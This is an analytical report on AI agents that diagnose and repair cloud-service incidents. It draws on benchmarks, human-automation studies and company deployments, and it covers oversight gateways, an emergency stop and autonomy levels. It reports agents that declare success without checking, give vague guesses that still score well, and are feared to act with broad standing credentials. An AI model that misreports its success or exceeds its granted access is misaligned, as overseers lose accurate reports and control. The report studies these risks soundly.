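The first two were common in all five models, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the agent's design and not in the models. In this design, one model directs the investigation, another writes and runs the code, and they exchange only short summaries. But all five models ran in the same design, so the comparison can't distinguish a weakness of the design from one that all the models share. Huang and colleagues' result is better evidence for the conclusion, because general coding agents did far better than this design when both used the same models.

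Kim and colleagues warned an agent in its prompt about the common mistakes, but it repeated the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. Letting the two parts of the agent see each other's code and full output reduced their communication errors by up to 15 percentage points, although Gemini 2.5 Pro still diagnosed only 3 of 41 incidents correctly in that experiment, up from 1.

All these models are from 2025, and newer ones write working code much more reliably. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate reasoning from such technical problems by giving six open models ready-made alerts and a map of the system, so they didn't have to write code or search raw data. Across 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, the models still showed 16 kinds of reasoning failure, some of which predicted whether the final diagnosis would be correct.

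Newer agents still stop at the first plausible explanation. In SREGym, every agent treated the first likely-looking anomaly as the failure it was supposed to find, even when the anomaly was only noise. Some agents found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating. Rachleff and colleagues, whose agent had scored 100 percent, write that agents in production still stop too early until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. They therefore added a second agent that looks for errors such as blaming a release merely because it was recent.

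Agents also declare success without checking. Sebin and colleagues examined 310 ITBench investigations by three models and found that poor verification was the strongest predictor of failure. It was 52 percent more common in Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. Comparing failed and successful runs also shows that some apparent mistakes are harmless. Another model, Kimi K2, repeated steps in more than 90 percent of its successful runs, and an engineer will also check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering.

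Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent can close an incident. This is better than trusting the agent's judgment, but a restart can clear an alert without fixing anything. Monitoring the system for an hour and comparing the result with the one expected from the diagnosis would catch more false recoveries.

In SREGym, agents often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed. After a wrong diagnosis, the repair still succeeded in 22 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the agent and whether there was noise. Sometimes the agent matched a symptom to a standard remedy that happened to work. In other runs it noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new theory and tried again. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

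This partly supports Tane, because persistence does solve incidents. But a failed attempt in a test system harms nobody, and SREGym checks the system's final state, so an agent could still have passed if one of its attempts had charged forty customers twice. Even a benchmark that scores repairs therefore doesn't estimate F, the harm done by a failed attempt, which is what Tane and Hochstein disagree about.

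### Whether the tests include anything unprecedented

SREGym comes closest to a test of new failures. Clark and colleagues divided its problems into those taken from older benchmarks, those with similar faults in different applications and components, and those with kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack. The table shows how often agents both diagnosed and repaired the failure, without noise:

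| Agent and model | From older benchmarks (34) | Similar faults, new places (43) | New kinds of failure (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

Scores changed little when a familiar kind of fault was moved to a new place, but they were much lower on the new kinds of failure. The first result is encouraging, because many incidents that are new to a company are ordinary faults in a component that has never failed before.

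One of the new kinds of failure closely resembles the shop's Friday incident. The testers set a hotel-booking application to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times, put it under heavy load and briefly slowed the processors. The retries kept the system overloaded after the slowdown ended. Agents reliably found the trigger in the application, but no agent identified both interacting parts. In one run, Codex found the shortage of resources and then dismissed the application's role as a side effect.

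In another problem, reads from a disk sometimes failed. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither tried to check the disk.

However, these failures are new only compared with older benchmarks. Engineers have known about failing disk sectors and floods of repeated requests for years, and both almost certainly appear in the models' training data. The low scores are therefore better evidence that agents struggle to connect causes in different layers of a system than that they struggle with novelty itself. This difficulty still matters for unprecedented incidents, which are often new combinations of familiar faults.

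Thirteen problems are also too few for a precise result. Claude Code's score on them rose from 28.2 percent (11 of 39 runs) to 48.7 percent (19 of 39) when noise, meaning unrelated disturbances, was added. Noise is unlikely to make diagnosis easier, so much of that difference is probably chance.

The more basic difficulty is that designers have to know about a fault before they can inject it. Nobody could have staged the shop's Friday incident until the team had written its review, and by then it was rare but no longer unprecedented. SecRespond deliberately uses known weaknesses and attacks chosen to resemble those on 372 real compromised computers. That makes the test more representative of ordinary attacks, but it favours common attacks over rare ones.

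Nobody designed the recorded failures, but a benchmark still needs a correct answer for each one. Xu and colleagues therefore removed failures when engineers could find no cause in the telemetry, when telemetry was missing, or when the engineers' conclusion differed from the label. These rules are sensible for a fair test, but they also remove the incidents that would be hardest for an on-call engineer, including any new kind of failure that did not look new. The prompt makes the test easier still by listing possible causes, since such a list could not include a cause that nobody had seen before.

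Models may also have seen the answers in training. The reports in CloudIR-Bench were on public web pages, and Tran and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had read them. They doubt this affected the results much, because the scores are low. ITBench-AA includes 19 tasks that its makers keep private, which protects that part of the test. SREGym is publicly available, and Clark and colleagues plan to turn it into a training environment. If an agent trained on SREGym's problems, its later score on them would be weak evidence of how well it handles new ones.

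SREGym can produce new problems, though. It has 47 basic faults, which testers can place in different services in 3,623 ways, giving about 6.6 million possible pairs. In most pairs the two faults would be unrelated, as in the tests by Li and colleagues that held out whole types of fault. But designers could look for pairs that cause an outage only together, and keep those pairs out of training. That would test agents on the most common kind of unprecedented incident, but it couldn't produce a cause that nobody has thought of.

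Most of these tests also give no credit for handing a case over to a person. Tran and colleagues checked 375 diagnoses by hand, 125 from each of three models, and found 26.4 percent correct. They marked 16 of these incorrect because the model reported too little evidence. The models had only a title and a summary, from which even a good engineer often couldn't name the cause. For one outage in which customers couldn't attach files to support requests, a model gave the cause as the "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a change to the system that distributes traffic. The vague answer still scored well on the benchmark's automatic measures, which compare wording, because it repeated the symptoms in much the same words. Such scoring rewards a plausible guess over an admission that evidence is missing, which is the opposite of what a deferral rule needs. ORCA-Bench's tasks without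 a fault are an improvement, but they test whether an agent can recognise that nothing is wrong, not whether it can recognise a problem beyond its ability.

Few benchmarks test on-call engineers on the same cases as agents. Engineers usually write or check the answers instead, with more time than an outage allows. A partial exception is Huang and colleagues' sample of tangled incidents, most of which people could not diagnose either. Without a comparison to engineers, an agent's low score isn't enough to decide who should handle an incident. With the earlier costs of 20 for a handover and 500 for a wrong action, calling a person is worthwhile if their chance of being right (q) exceeds the agent's (p) by more than 0.04. On ORCA-Bench's vaguest reports, where an agent is right 10 percent of the time, an engineer would have to be right more than 14 percent of the time. Most engineers could probably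 manage that, but the benchmark has no figure for them.

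## Experiments on people working with automation that fails or meets a new case

Whether the common rule makes sense also depends on q, the chance that the person who takes over is right. The best-known reason to expect a low q comes from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's short paper on industrial plants and aircraft, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automation takes over the routine work, leaves people with the hardest cases and removes the practice that those cases require.

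The argument is that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, plus the job of watching the automation and taking over when it fails. A takeover usually means that something is wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less from lack of practice. Physical control gets clumsy without use. People learn how the plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens, and the less often they use that knowledge, the harder it is to recall. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time.

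People are also poor at monitoring automation. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to check those decisions.

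Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. The shop's engineer, who had dealt with all four earlier outages, is like the operators who had run the plants by hand.

Most of this is reasoning, with a few experiments cited, and chemical plants differ from cloud services. On-call engineers don't need manual dexterity, and they wait for a page rather than watch a display. But they still need to know how the system behaves and what state it is in. Later experiments have tested several steps of the reasoning separately.

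### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In an experiment published in 2013, Steve Casner of NASA and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well people handle the cases that automation leaves to them. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones they had practised in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways that training doesn't normally cover, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

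The pilots knew the right response to each emergency, so they probably had trouble recognising which one they were in. Geven says that pilots never practise this in ordinary drills because they know what is coming and when. An engineer who has restarted the payment service four times after the same alert has had similar training.

The result also supports the NASA review's finding that crews rarely did well in emergencies without a checklist. Here the researchers chose the events rather than relying on voluntary reports. Although the emergencies were not new, a change in how they appeared was enough to make experienced pilots go wrong.

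Surprise itself can impair how people respond. Vector (2017), a New Zealand aviation-safety magazine, describes a simulator study by Wayne Martin of the University of Southern Queensland in which only 5 of 18 pilots responded well when startled. A startled pilot can take up to 30 seconds to think clearly again. That is a long time near the ground, but it would matter little in an hour-long outage unless the engineer approved a restart during those 30 seconds.

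### Taking over when the automation stops

If Bainbridge is right that people lose track of work they are not doing, then the more a machine has been doing, the worse people should perform when they take over from it. Researchers tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included flying drones, controlling air traffic and running a simulated plant. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within these stages or took on later ones.

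Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means results improved with every step up in automation, −1 means they worsened with every step, and 0 means there was no trend.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
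| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked, but worsened it once people had to do the job by hand. The harm is much less certain than the benefit. Only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found it, and its p-value of 0.03 came from a test for a decline alone. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.06. The results on awareness were also mixed, with a loss in five experiments, no effect in four and a gain in two.

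The trade-off looked steepest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. A more solid result would matter a good deal for incident agents, because an agent makes the same change when it goes from listing evidence to proposing a restart.

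Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students and only three used experts. Experiments with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator did not show the expected trade-off. The researchers argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple systems, so it isn't practical to use general rules about degrees of automation to predict how people will perform in a complex plant. Operators also have years of training, written procedures and colleagues beside them, any of which could make up for a loss of awareness. But licensed crews are scarce, and experiments with few crews can easily miss a moderate effect.

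On-call engineers are experts like the nuclear operators, but they often start work on an incident alone, and they have no procedure for an unprecedented one. They may therefore be more vulnerable to automation failures than the control-room results suggest.

How much this matters depends on how soon the system needs a response. Bainbridge recommends automatically stopping plants that can stop cheaply and safely. If a failure becomes uncontrollable within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Between these cases, a person can respond if the process stays stable for several minutes while they work out what is happening. An easily reversed mitigation could put many software incidents in this middle group. For example, if the shop's agent had switched off September's discount feature, the engineer could have investigated while customers paid.

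Automation can also hide a failure until it is large. Bainbridge describes controllers that compensate for a growing fault, so that nobody notices the trend until it is beyond control. An agent that restarts a leaking service every night could hide the leak in the same way. She recommends that the automation report unusual corrections as well as unusual results. For example, a team could have the agent page someone when it has applied the same fix three times in a week, even if the fix worked each time.

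In the pooled experiments on breakdowns, the automation stopped and the person took over. An agent that has misdiagnosed an incident keeps working, so the engineer first has to realise that it is wrong.

### Judging an answer that may be wrong

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how well 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed patients with and without AI. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

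Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when its predictions were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100 percent because it was measured by how well the ratings separated emergency patients from the others. For example, if participants working without AI give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, the gap is 4 points. A 60 percent improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points. A 100 percent fall closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. After a 120 percent fall, the gap is −0.8, so participants are slightly more worried about the patients who are safe.

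The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it, and its misleading predictions led them to get those cases wrong.

An average score would hide this. If the predictions improve performance by 60 percent in nine cases out of ten and reduce it by 110 percent in the tenth, performance still improves by 43 percent on average. With those figures, the average stays positive until more than a third of the predictions are misleading. An incident agent that is usually wrong about new incidents and usually right about the rest could therefore improve a team's average while making its engineers worse at the new incidents, which the common rule assigns to them.

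Explanations did not solve the problem. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes. Performance collapsed even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Notes without a prediction also improved performance in some cases and worsened it in others, but by less. This gives some support for showing an engineer the evidence without the agent's conclusion when that conclusion is doubtful. The engineer would benefit less when the agent is right, but would be less likely to follow it when it is wrong.

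The experiment is a limited guide to on-call work. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how well experts resist bad advice, although Morey and colleagues write that, across studies, years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. The participants also judged records on a screen and could not examine the patient, whereas an engineer can query the live system and so has more chances to discover that a diagnosis is wrong.

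Qualified doctors changed their minds in much the same way. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment choices by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. These doctors had already given an answer, and many dropped a correct one, so having engineers write down their own diagnosis before reading the agent's is not enough protection. The rise in confidence is also a problem for any procedure that relies on reviewers to speak up when in doubt.

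Bainbridge doubted that simpler ways of keeping a reviewer alert would work. Managers sometimes required operators to keep a written log of instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing them. An engineer who has to type a reason for approving a restart could easily do so without thinking about it. Thorough checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. If people must check each decision, she argues, the computer has to reach it by a method and at a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

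Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and poorly. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) presents this as a minimum requirement for safety-critical work. A software team could run a small version of this test by replaying 20 old incidents, attaching a wrong agent report to five of them, and counting how many of the wrong reports its engineers catch.

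### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected both physical and mental skills to decline. In 2014, NASA researchers published a test of 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a 747 simulator with different automatic systems switched off. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer switched off.

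The thinking that goes with manual flying had suffered more. When the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one got through an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Nearly all of them could still tune in a beacon and fly to it. The more serious errors came when they did not check where they were and what had to happen next. The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such failures. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing:

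| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong. The difficulty was working out what the problem was before it did harm. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. If engineers are similar, they will still know how to restart a service or undo a release after a year of letting the agent do these things, but they will be slower to find the cause when the symptoms make no sense.

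The pilots whose minds wandered more during the flights made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This may mean that people keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing. It may also mean that some pilots are generally more attentive than others.

The experiment can't show that automation caused the errors, because it had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without it. An experiment published in 1971 comes closer to showing this. Researchers trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their manual skills held up well, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. However, these pilots had stopped flying altogether, which is more drastic than having a computer do part of the job.

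A study published in 2025 examined four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible polyps during colonoscopies. Once the AI was in place, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had its help. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

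A drop of that size within three months is worrying, but the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. To show that the AI caused the drop, researchers would have to choose at random which centres get it and then test the doctors at all of them without it. The nurse experiment supports a causal claim more directly, because people judged the same cases with and without predictions. But it measured only the immediate effect of bad advice, not changes in skill over time.

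Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of on-call engineers. Budichenko's warning that senior engineers lose skill by relying on the agent is plausible but is not a measurement. Asking the engineers would not settle the question either, because people can misjudge how a tool affects their work. AI Frontiers mentions an experiment by the evaluation group METR in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. Today's tools are far better than the early 2025 ones in that experiment, but people's ability to judge their own performance has probably not improved as much. A large company could test for skill loss by giving the agent to a randomly chosen half of its teams and, six months later, having engineers from both halves diagnose the same staged failures without the agent.

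### The dispute over preserving manual skill

Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write in *AI in SRE* that, as AI takes over low-level mitigation, "attempting to artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They argue that AI coding tools may quadruple the number of software changes, and that people cannot handle the resulting incidents by hand. They think engineers should instead set the limits within which agents act, check the examples Google uses as correct answers when evaluating its agents, and govern how the agents behave.

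Some skills become obsolete. None of the 16 pilots in the NASA test still practised navigating by radio beacon alone, and requiring them to practise it every week for its own sake would be odd. Having people handle routine incidents also slows repairs and interrupts their sleep.

But Papapanagiotou and colleagues still rely on people for new situations that take several steps to resolve, at least until agents reach full autonomy, and they want automation to free engineers for those problems. Engineers who have stopped diagnosing ordinary failures will be badly prepared for them. Even checking the examples requires someone who can tell a correct mitigation from one that only looks plausible. If Bainbridge is right that people learn how a system behaves by working on it, engineers need experience diagnosing ordinary failures to do this new job, and those hired in five years' time may not have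 any.

Google used to give different advice. Its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* warned that engineers who look after very quiet systems lose touch with them, and recommended that everyone go on call at least once or twice a quarter and practise on simulated outages. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual.

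Keeping some routine incidents for practice need not take much time. In the earlier example of an archive with 200 incidents, the 170 repeats took half an hour each. If people handled every tenth repeat, they would spend 8.5 hours on 17 incidents, or about three incidents each for a team of six. The agent could have its fix ready and apply it if the engineer had not succeeded within ten minutes, which would limit the delay for customers. A team should exclude incidents in which a ten-minute delay would matter.

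It is less clear how much this would help. The 18 pilots had practised their emergencies and still struggled when the same emergencies looked different. An engineer who follows a runbook for the fifth time is mostly practising following it. Bainbridge similarly criticises training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them for intelligence. Engineers do learn from routine incidents what the system normally looks like, including details such as the network-error counter that is always noisy under load. To learn more than that, they would have to diagnose the incidents without the runbook or the agent's report.

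Google's engineers are therefore probably right about the manual execution of known fixes, a skill that people seem to retain easily and that agents can perform faster. The case for preserving diagnostic skill is much stronger, because it fades more easily and people still need it for new incidents. Routine incidents are one way to practise it, but possibly not the best.

### Practice that prepares people for surprises

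In 2018, Dutch researchers tested a better way to train pilots, using 20 airline pilots in two groups of ten. They assigned most pilots at random and moved a few to balance the groups' experience. Both groups practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light aircraft that few of them knew well. The researchers told one group which failure to expect and had them repeat near-identical versions of it. The other group knew only that something would go wrong, and faced a mix of failures that varied in timing, side affected and wind.

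Everyone then flew a surprise test in which one engine lost most of its power and the rudder later malfunctioned. The pilots had practised both failures, but never landing with both at once. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training, four of whom lost control in the air. The groups had spent the same time in the simulator and were equally good at steering, so the training probably explains the difference.

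This is encouraging for on-call teams because the test, like the shop's Friday incident, combined familiar faults in a new way. Another test used a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither group had practised. Pilots with varied training identified the problem in 118 seconds on average and the others in 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. So the training seems to have taught pilots how engines, rudder and speed affect each other, rather than a general ability to handle the unexpected. The groups were small. The pilots also took the tests straight after practising, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

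In the earlier NASA test, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airline, but they did no better than the others when instruments failed. The researchers suspect the training didn't help because such sessions repeat a few familiar failures.

Pilots can also practise handling the surprise itself. The Dutch research centre NLR and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for crews to use when something startles them, and trained forty KLM pilots in simulators. They did this work for EASA, the European aviation regulator. They designed the training to fit into an airline's normal training session, so other airlines could adopt it without much extra simulator time.

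Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Trainers can, however, use faults that they know and the trainee doesn't, and teach general strategies for working from what is known. Software teams already have the equipment for this. Engineers could practise on the same kind of staged failures that SREGym uses to test agents, including pairs of faults that cause an outage only when they occur together. An organiser could leave the alert vague, add unrelated disturbances, and sometimes supply a confident but wrong report from the agent. Practising once a year is probably too seldom, given how much pilots forgot in four months.

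Such drills would also let a team estimate q, which benchmarks do not measure. The team would record how often its engineers find the cause, both alone and after reading the agent's report, for the same failures on which it can measure p.

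## How operators divide incident work today and what they report

Companies that use incident agents seldom publish how often the agent (p) or the engineer (q) is right about a new incident. Most of them divide the work by limiting what the agent may change in the running system. Nearly all the evidence on these arrangements comes from companies that build or sell the agents.

### Google's five levels

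Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy for Google's agents. Software does the monitoring at every level, since even at L0 an engineer starts from an alert. The other tasks pass to automation in steps:

| Level | Investigates | Approves a mitigation | Carries it out | Directs a response with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
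| L2 | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person |
| L4 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Operators commonly follow the L3 division, in which the agent acts alone only in specific, well-defined scenarios and people handle new situations that take several steps. An L4 agent would handle those situations too, trying another mitigation if the first failed and undoing any that made things worse.

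Google's AI Operator, the agent that responds first to alerts, needs a person's approval for critical operations (level L2) but acts alone on minor incidents (level L3). Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain what happens when a minor incident calls for a critical operation. Presumably a person has to approve it.

After a mitigation, AI Operator waits for a set period. It stops if the alert has cleared. Otherwise, it investigates again and forms a new plan. With a five-minute wait, it would have counted Friday's restart at the shop as a success.

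To move from L2 to L3, an agent needs a sustained record of success on incidents whose correct mitigation human experts have verified. An agent that proposes a rollback gets no credit unless it also names the right program and version. Google collects many of these verified mitigations when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. Software suggests what the mitigation was, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This saves work, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right. As with any test on old incidents, a good record is weak evidence of how an agent will handle new ones.

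### The gateway between the agent and the system

AI Operator cannot change anything directly. It sends each request to a separate control system, Actus, which turns the request into a plan and does a dry run to predict the effects. Actus also checks that the action concerns an open incident and does not conflict with another action in progress. For example, before an agent can "drain" a group of servers by sending their traffic elsewhere, Actus checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity. Actus runs the same checks when a person makes the request.

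If an agent asks to act alone but Actus finds a high risk score or an abnormal state in the running system, Actus downgrades the request to L2 and asks an engineer for approval. Engineers can also use an emergency stop, the "Red Button", to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once.

These safeguards do not depend on the agent's confidence or on anyone recognising that the incident is new, so they are especially useful for unprecedented incidents. But they catch only the kinds of harm that someone has written a check for. The shop's restart would probably have passed, because an incident was open, nothing else was in progress, and a dry run might not have revealed the half-finished payments. A large new failure could also make the whole system look abnormal, and Actus would then send many approval requests to the same few engineers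 at once.

AI Operator hands an incident to an engineer when it cannot find the root cause or when the case falls outside its limits. It posts its whole investigation history in Google's incident tool so that the engineer does not have to start again. Google has not published how long engineers take to read such a history or how quickly they then fix the incident. In a companion article, also called *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser add that Google's business continuity plans must cover failures of the AI.

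### What Google measured

Google ran an A/B test of one of its simpler tools, which gives the engineer a single likely cause and steps for checking it, and leaves the rest to the engineer. The average time to mitigate was 10 percent lower with the tool. A/B tests normally assign cases at random, so the incidents handled with and without the tool should be a similar mix. This makes the figure more trustworthy than most in this field, although Google gives no margin of error and no separate result for new incidents.

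The other figure is larger and harder to interpret. Google reports that its investigation dashboards, which collect the most relevant evidence for each incident, cut the time to mitigate by roughly 44 percent "for supported incidents", but it does not explain what it compared these incidents with. The dashboards rely on more than a hundred troubleshooting programs that product teams wrote for their own services, so the supported incidents may be ones that teams understood well and could have fixed quickly anyway. Teams are less likely to have written a program that checks for the symptoms of an unprecedented incident.

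Another Google system, Detectr, is meant to catch new failures. It uses a language model to group complaints from social media, support requests and forums, and reports possible outages that ordinary monitoring has missed. Google credits it with reducing the impact of outages by hundreds of hours in total. Detectr partly addresses the problem of imperceptible novelty, because customers may notice a failure that produces nothing unusual in the telemetry.

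### Amazon's triage agent

An Amazon team uses an agent with much narrower powers. The team runs the service that carries requests from Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to the language models behind it. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read data. Its credentials for the team's cloud accounts are read-only, and the team can put controls on the few calls that do more than read data.

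The agent has 107 playbooks, but it starts each investigation with only an index of them, then loads the full text of one that matches the ticket. Loading them all would fill its context, the text it can consider at once, with instructions for alarms that have not fired. When a judgment is hard, the agent asks models from three different providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, narrowing the cause to a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity and recommending a next step. The agent had done nearly all the reading, but the evidence did not settle whether to escalate or work on the bug. The on-call engineer read the report and made that choice in a one-sentence reply.

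The 13 minutes is the time to the agent's diagnosis, not to customers' recovery. It may also be too long for some outages. Google allows about two minutes for the agents that add context to its alerts, because any delay is harmful.

### Claude in Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic's engineers use the company's model, Claude, to investigate failures of the service that runs Claude. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk from March 2026, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the company, says Claude can't fix incidents by itself. He considers it superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at working out causes.

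Palcuie's best example comes from New Year's Eve, when server errors were rising. Claude found a bug that occurred when a request contained exactly 22 images. It then traced these requests to about 200 accounts, all of which had started that night. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created from the same template, most of them still unused. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug and not called the team that handles account abuse.

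Palcuie's example of Claude failing is a frequent incident in which the service loses its cache, the intermediate results it stores to avoid reprocessing text. The service then has to process many prompts again, and the graphs show requests doubling as errors appear. Claude has taken this for a rise in demand and recommended more servers, and Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He can add a note about the cache to its instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

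Here the agent did well on an unusual incident and badly on a recurring one, the opposite of what the common rule assumes. These are two anecdotes, and the models have improved since. The difference is plausibly because Claude could answer each question about the accounts by running another query, while the cache problem required it to doubt the obvious interpretation of a graph.

Another team at Anthropic uses Claude as first responder when the systems that test and release its software fail. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an article that also promotes the product, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening, 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off, and judged it safe to switch back. An engineer asked a colleague to do so, and Claude confirmed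 three minutes later that the problem was gone.

For most fixes, Claude prepares a code change that an engineer reviews and merges. The engineer has also built a separate agent that uses his permissions to automatically increase or reduce traffic to new features. Google prohibits agents from holding their developers' standing credentials, because a single bad instruction could then do as much damage as the developer's account allows.

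### How a new incident becomes a familiar one

After a new incident, the Kiro team's agent drafts a new playbook or a change to an existing one, and an engineer reviews it like any other code change. The playbook then goes into the index, so the agent can load it when a similar ticket arrives. In one investigation of a new model, the agent found that 96.5 percent of the errors came from two of the service's isolated groups of servers. The team used this process to add a step for checking each group to the rate-limit playbook on the same night as the incident.

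A playbook written that quickly has worked once at most, so the incident is still rare rather than recurring. It would be sensible to mark such playbooks as untested until they work again, and to keep asking for approval until then.

The routine also depends on what the agent stores. Somarouthu reports that the step that captures lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. The team adds each stored correction to every future session, so a bad entry could affect unrelated investigations.

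Reviewing the entries is the obvious protection, but it competes with more urgent work. In *The Future of AI*, Genkin (2025) describes a Microsoft system that writes a troubleshooting guide after each new incident, including ones that have never happened before, and submits it for human approval. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* describes a field study at another software team. Eight on-call engineers worked for eight weeks without an agent, then for eight weeks with one that asked them to review its proposed runbook changes. The engineers were expected to update documentation, but nobody enforced this, and active incidents came first. Drafts could easily pile up unread, or engineers could approve them without much thought.

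At Anthropic, Claude automatically adds lessons to its log and reads the log at the start of every investigation. The team moves a pattern into Claude's permanent instructions only after it has appeared several times. This keeps the instructions tidy, but an incorrect lesson in the log can still influence investigations. In tests by Huang and colleagues, an agent that adopted lessons without fully testing them did worse than one with no lessons.

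### Microsoft's deployed systems

CoreSec, which diagnoses faults in Azure's networks and abstains when the evidence is poor, has one of the better public records of its mistakes. Gaikwad and Pandey report about 700 wrong repairs among roughly 712,000 incidents, and say that post-incident reviews corrected only about four of its diagnoses a year. This suggests that most mistakes never reach such a review. They list new kinds of failure as a limitation because CoreSec's rules depend on past patterns continuing, and engineers sometimes have to add a new source of telemetry to cover such failures.

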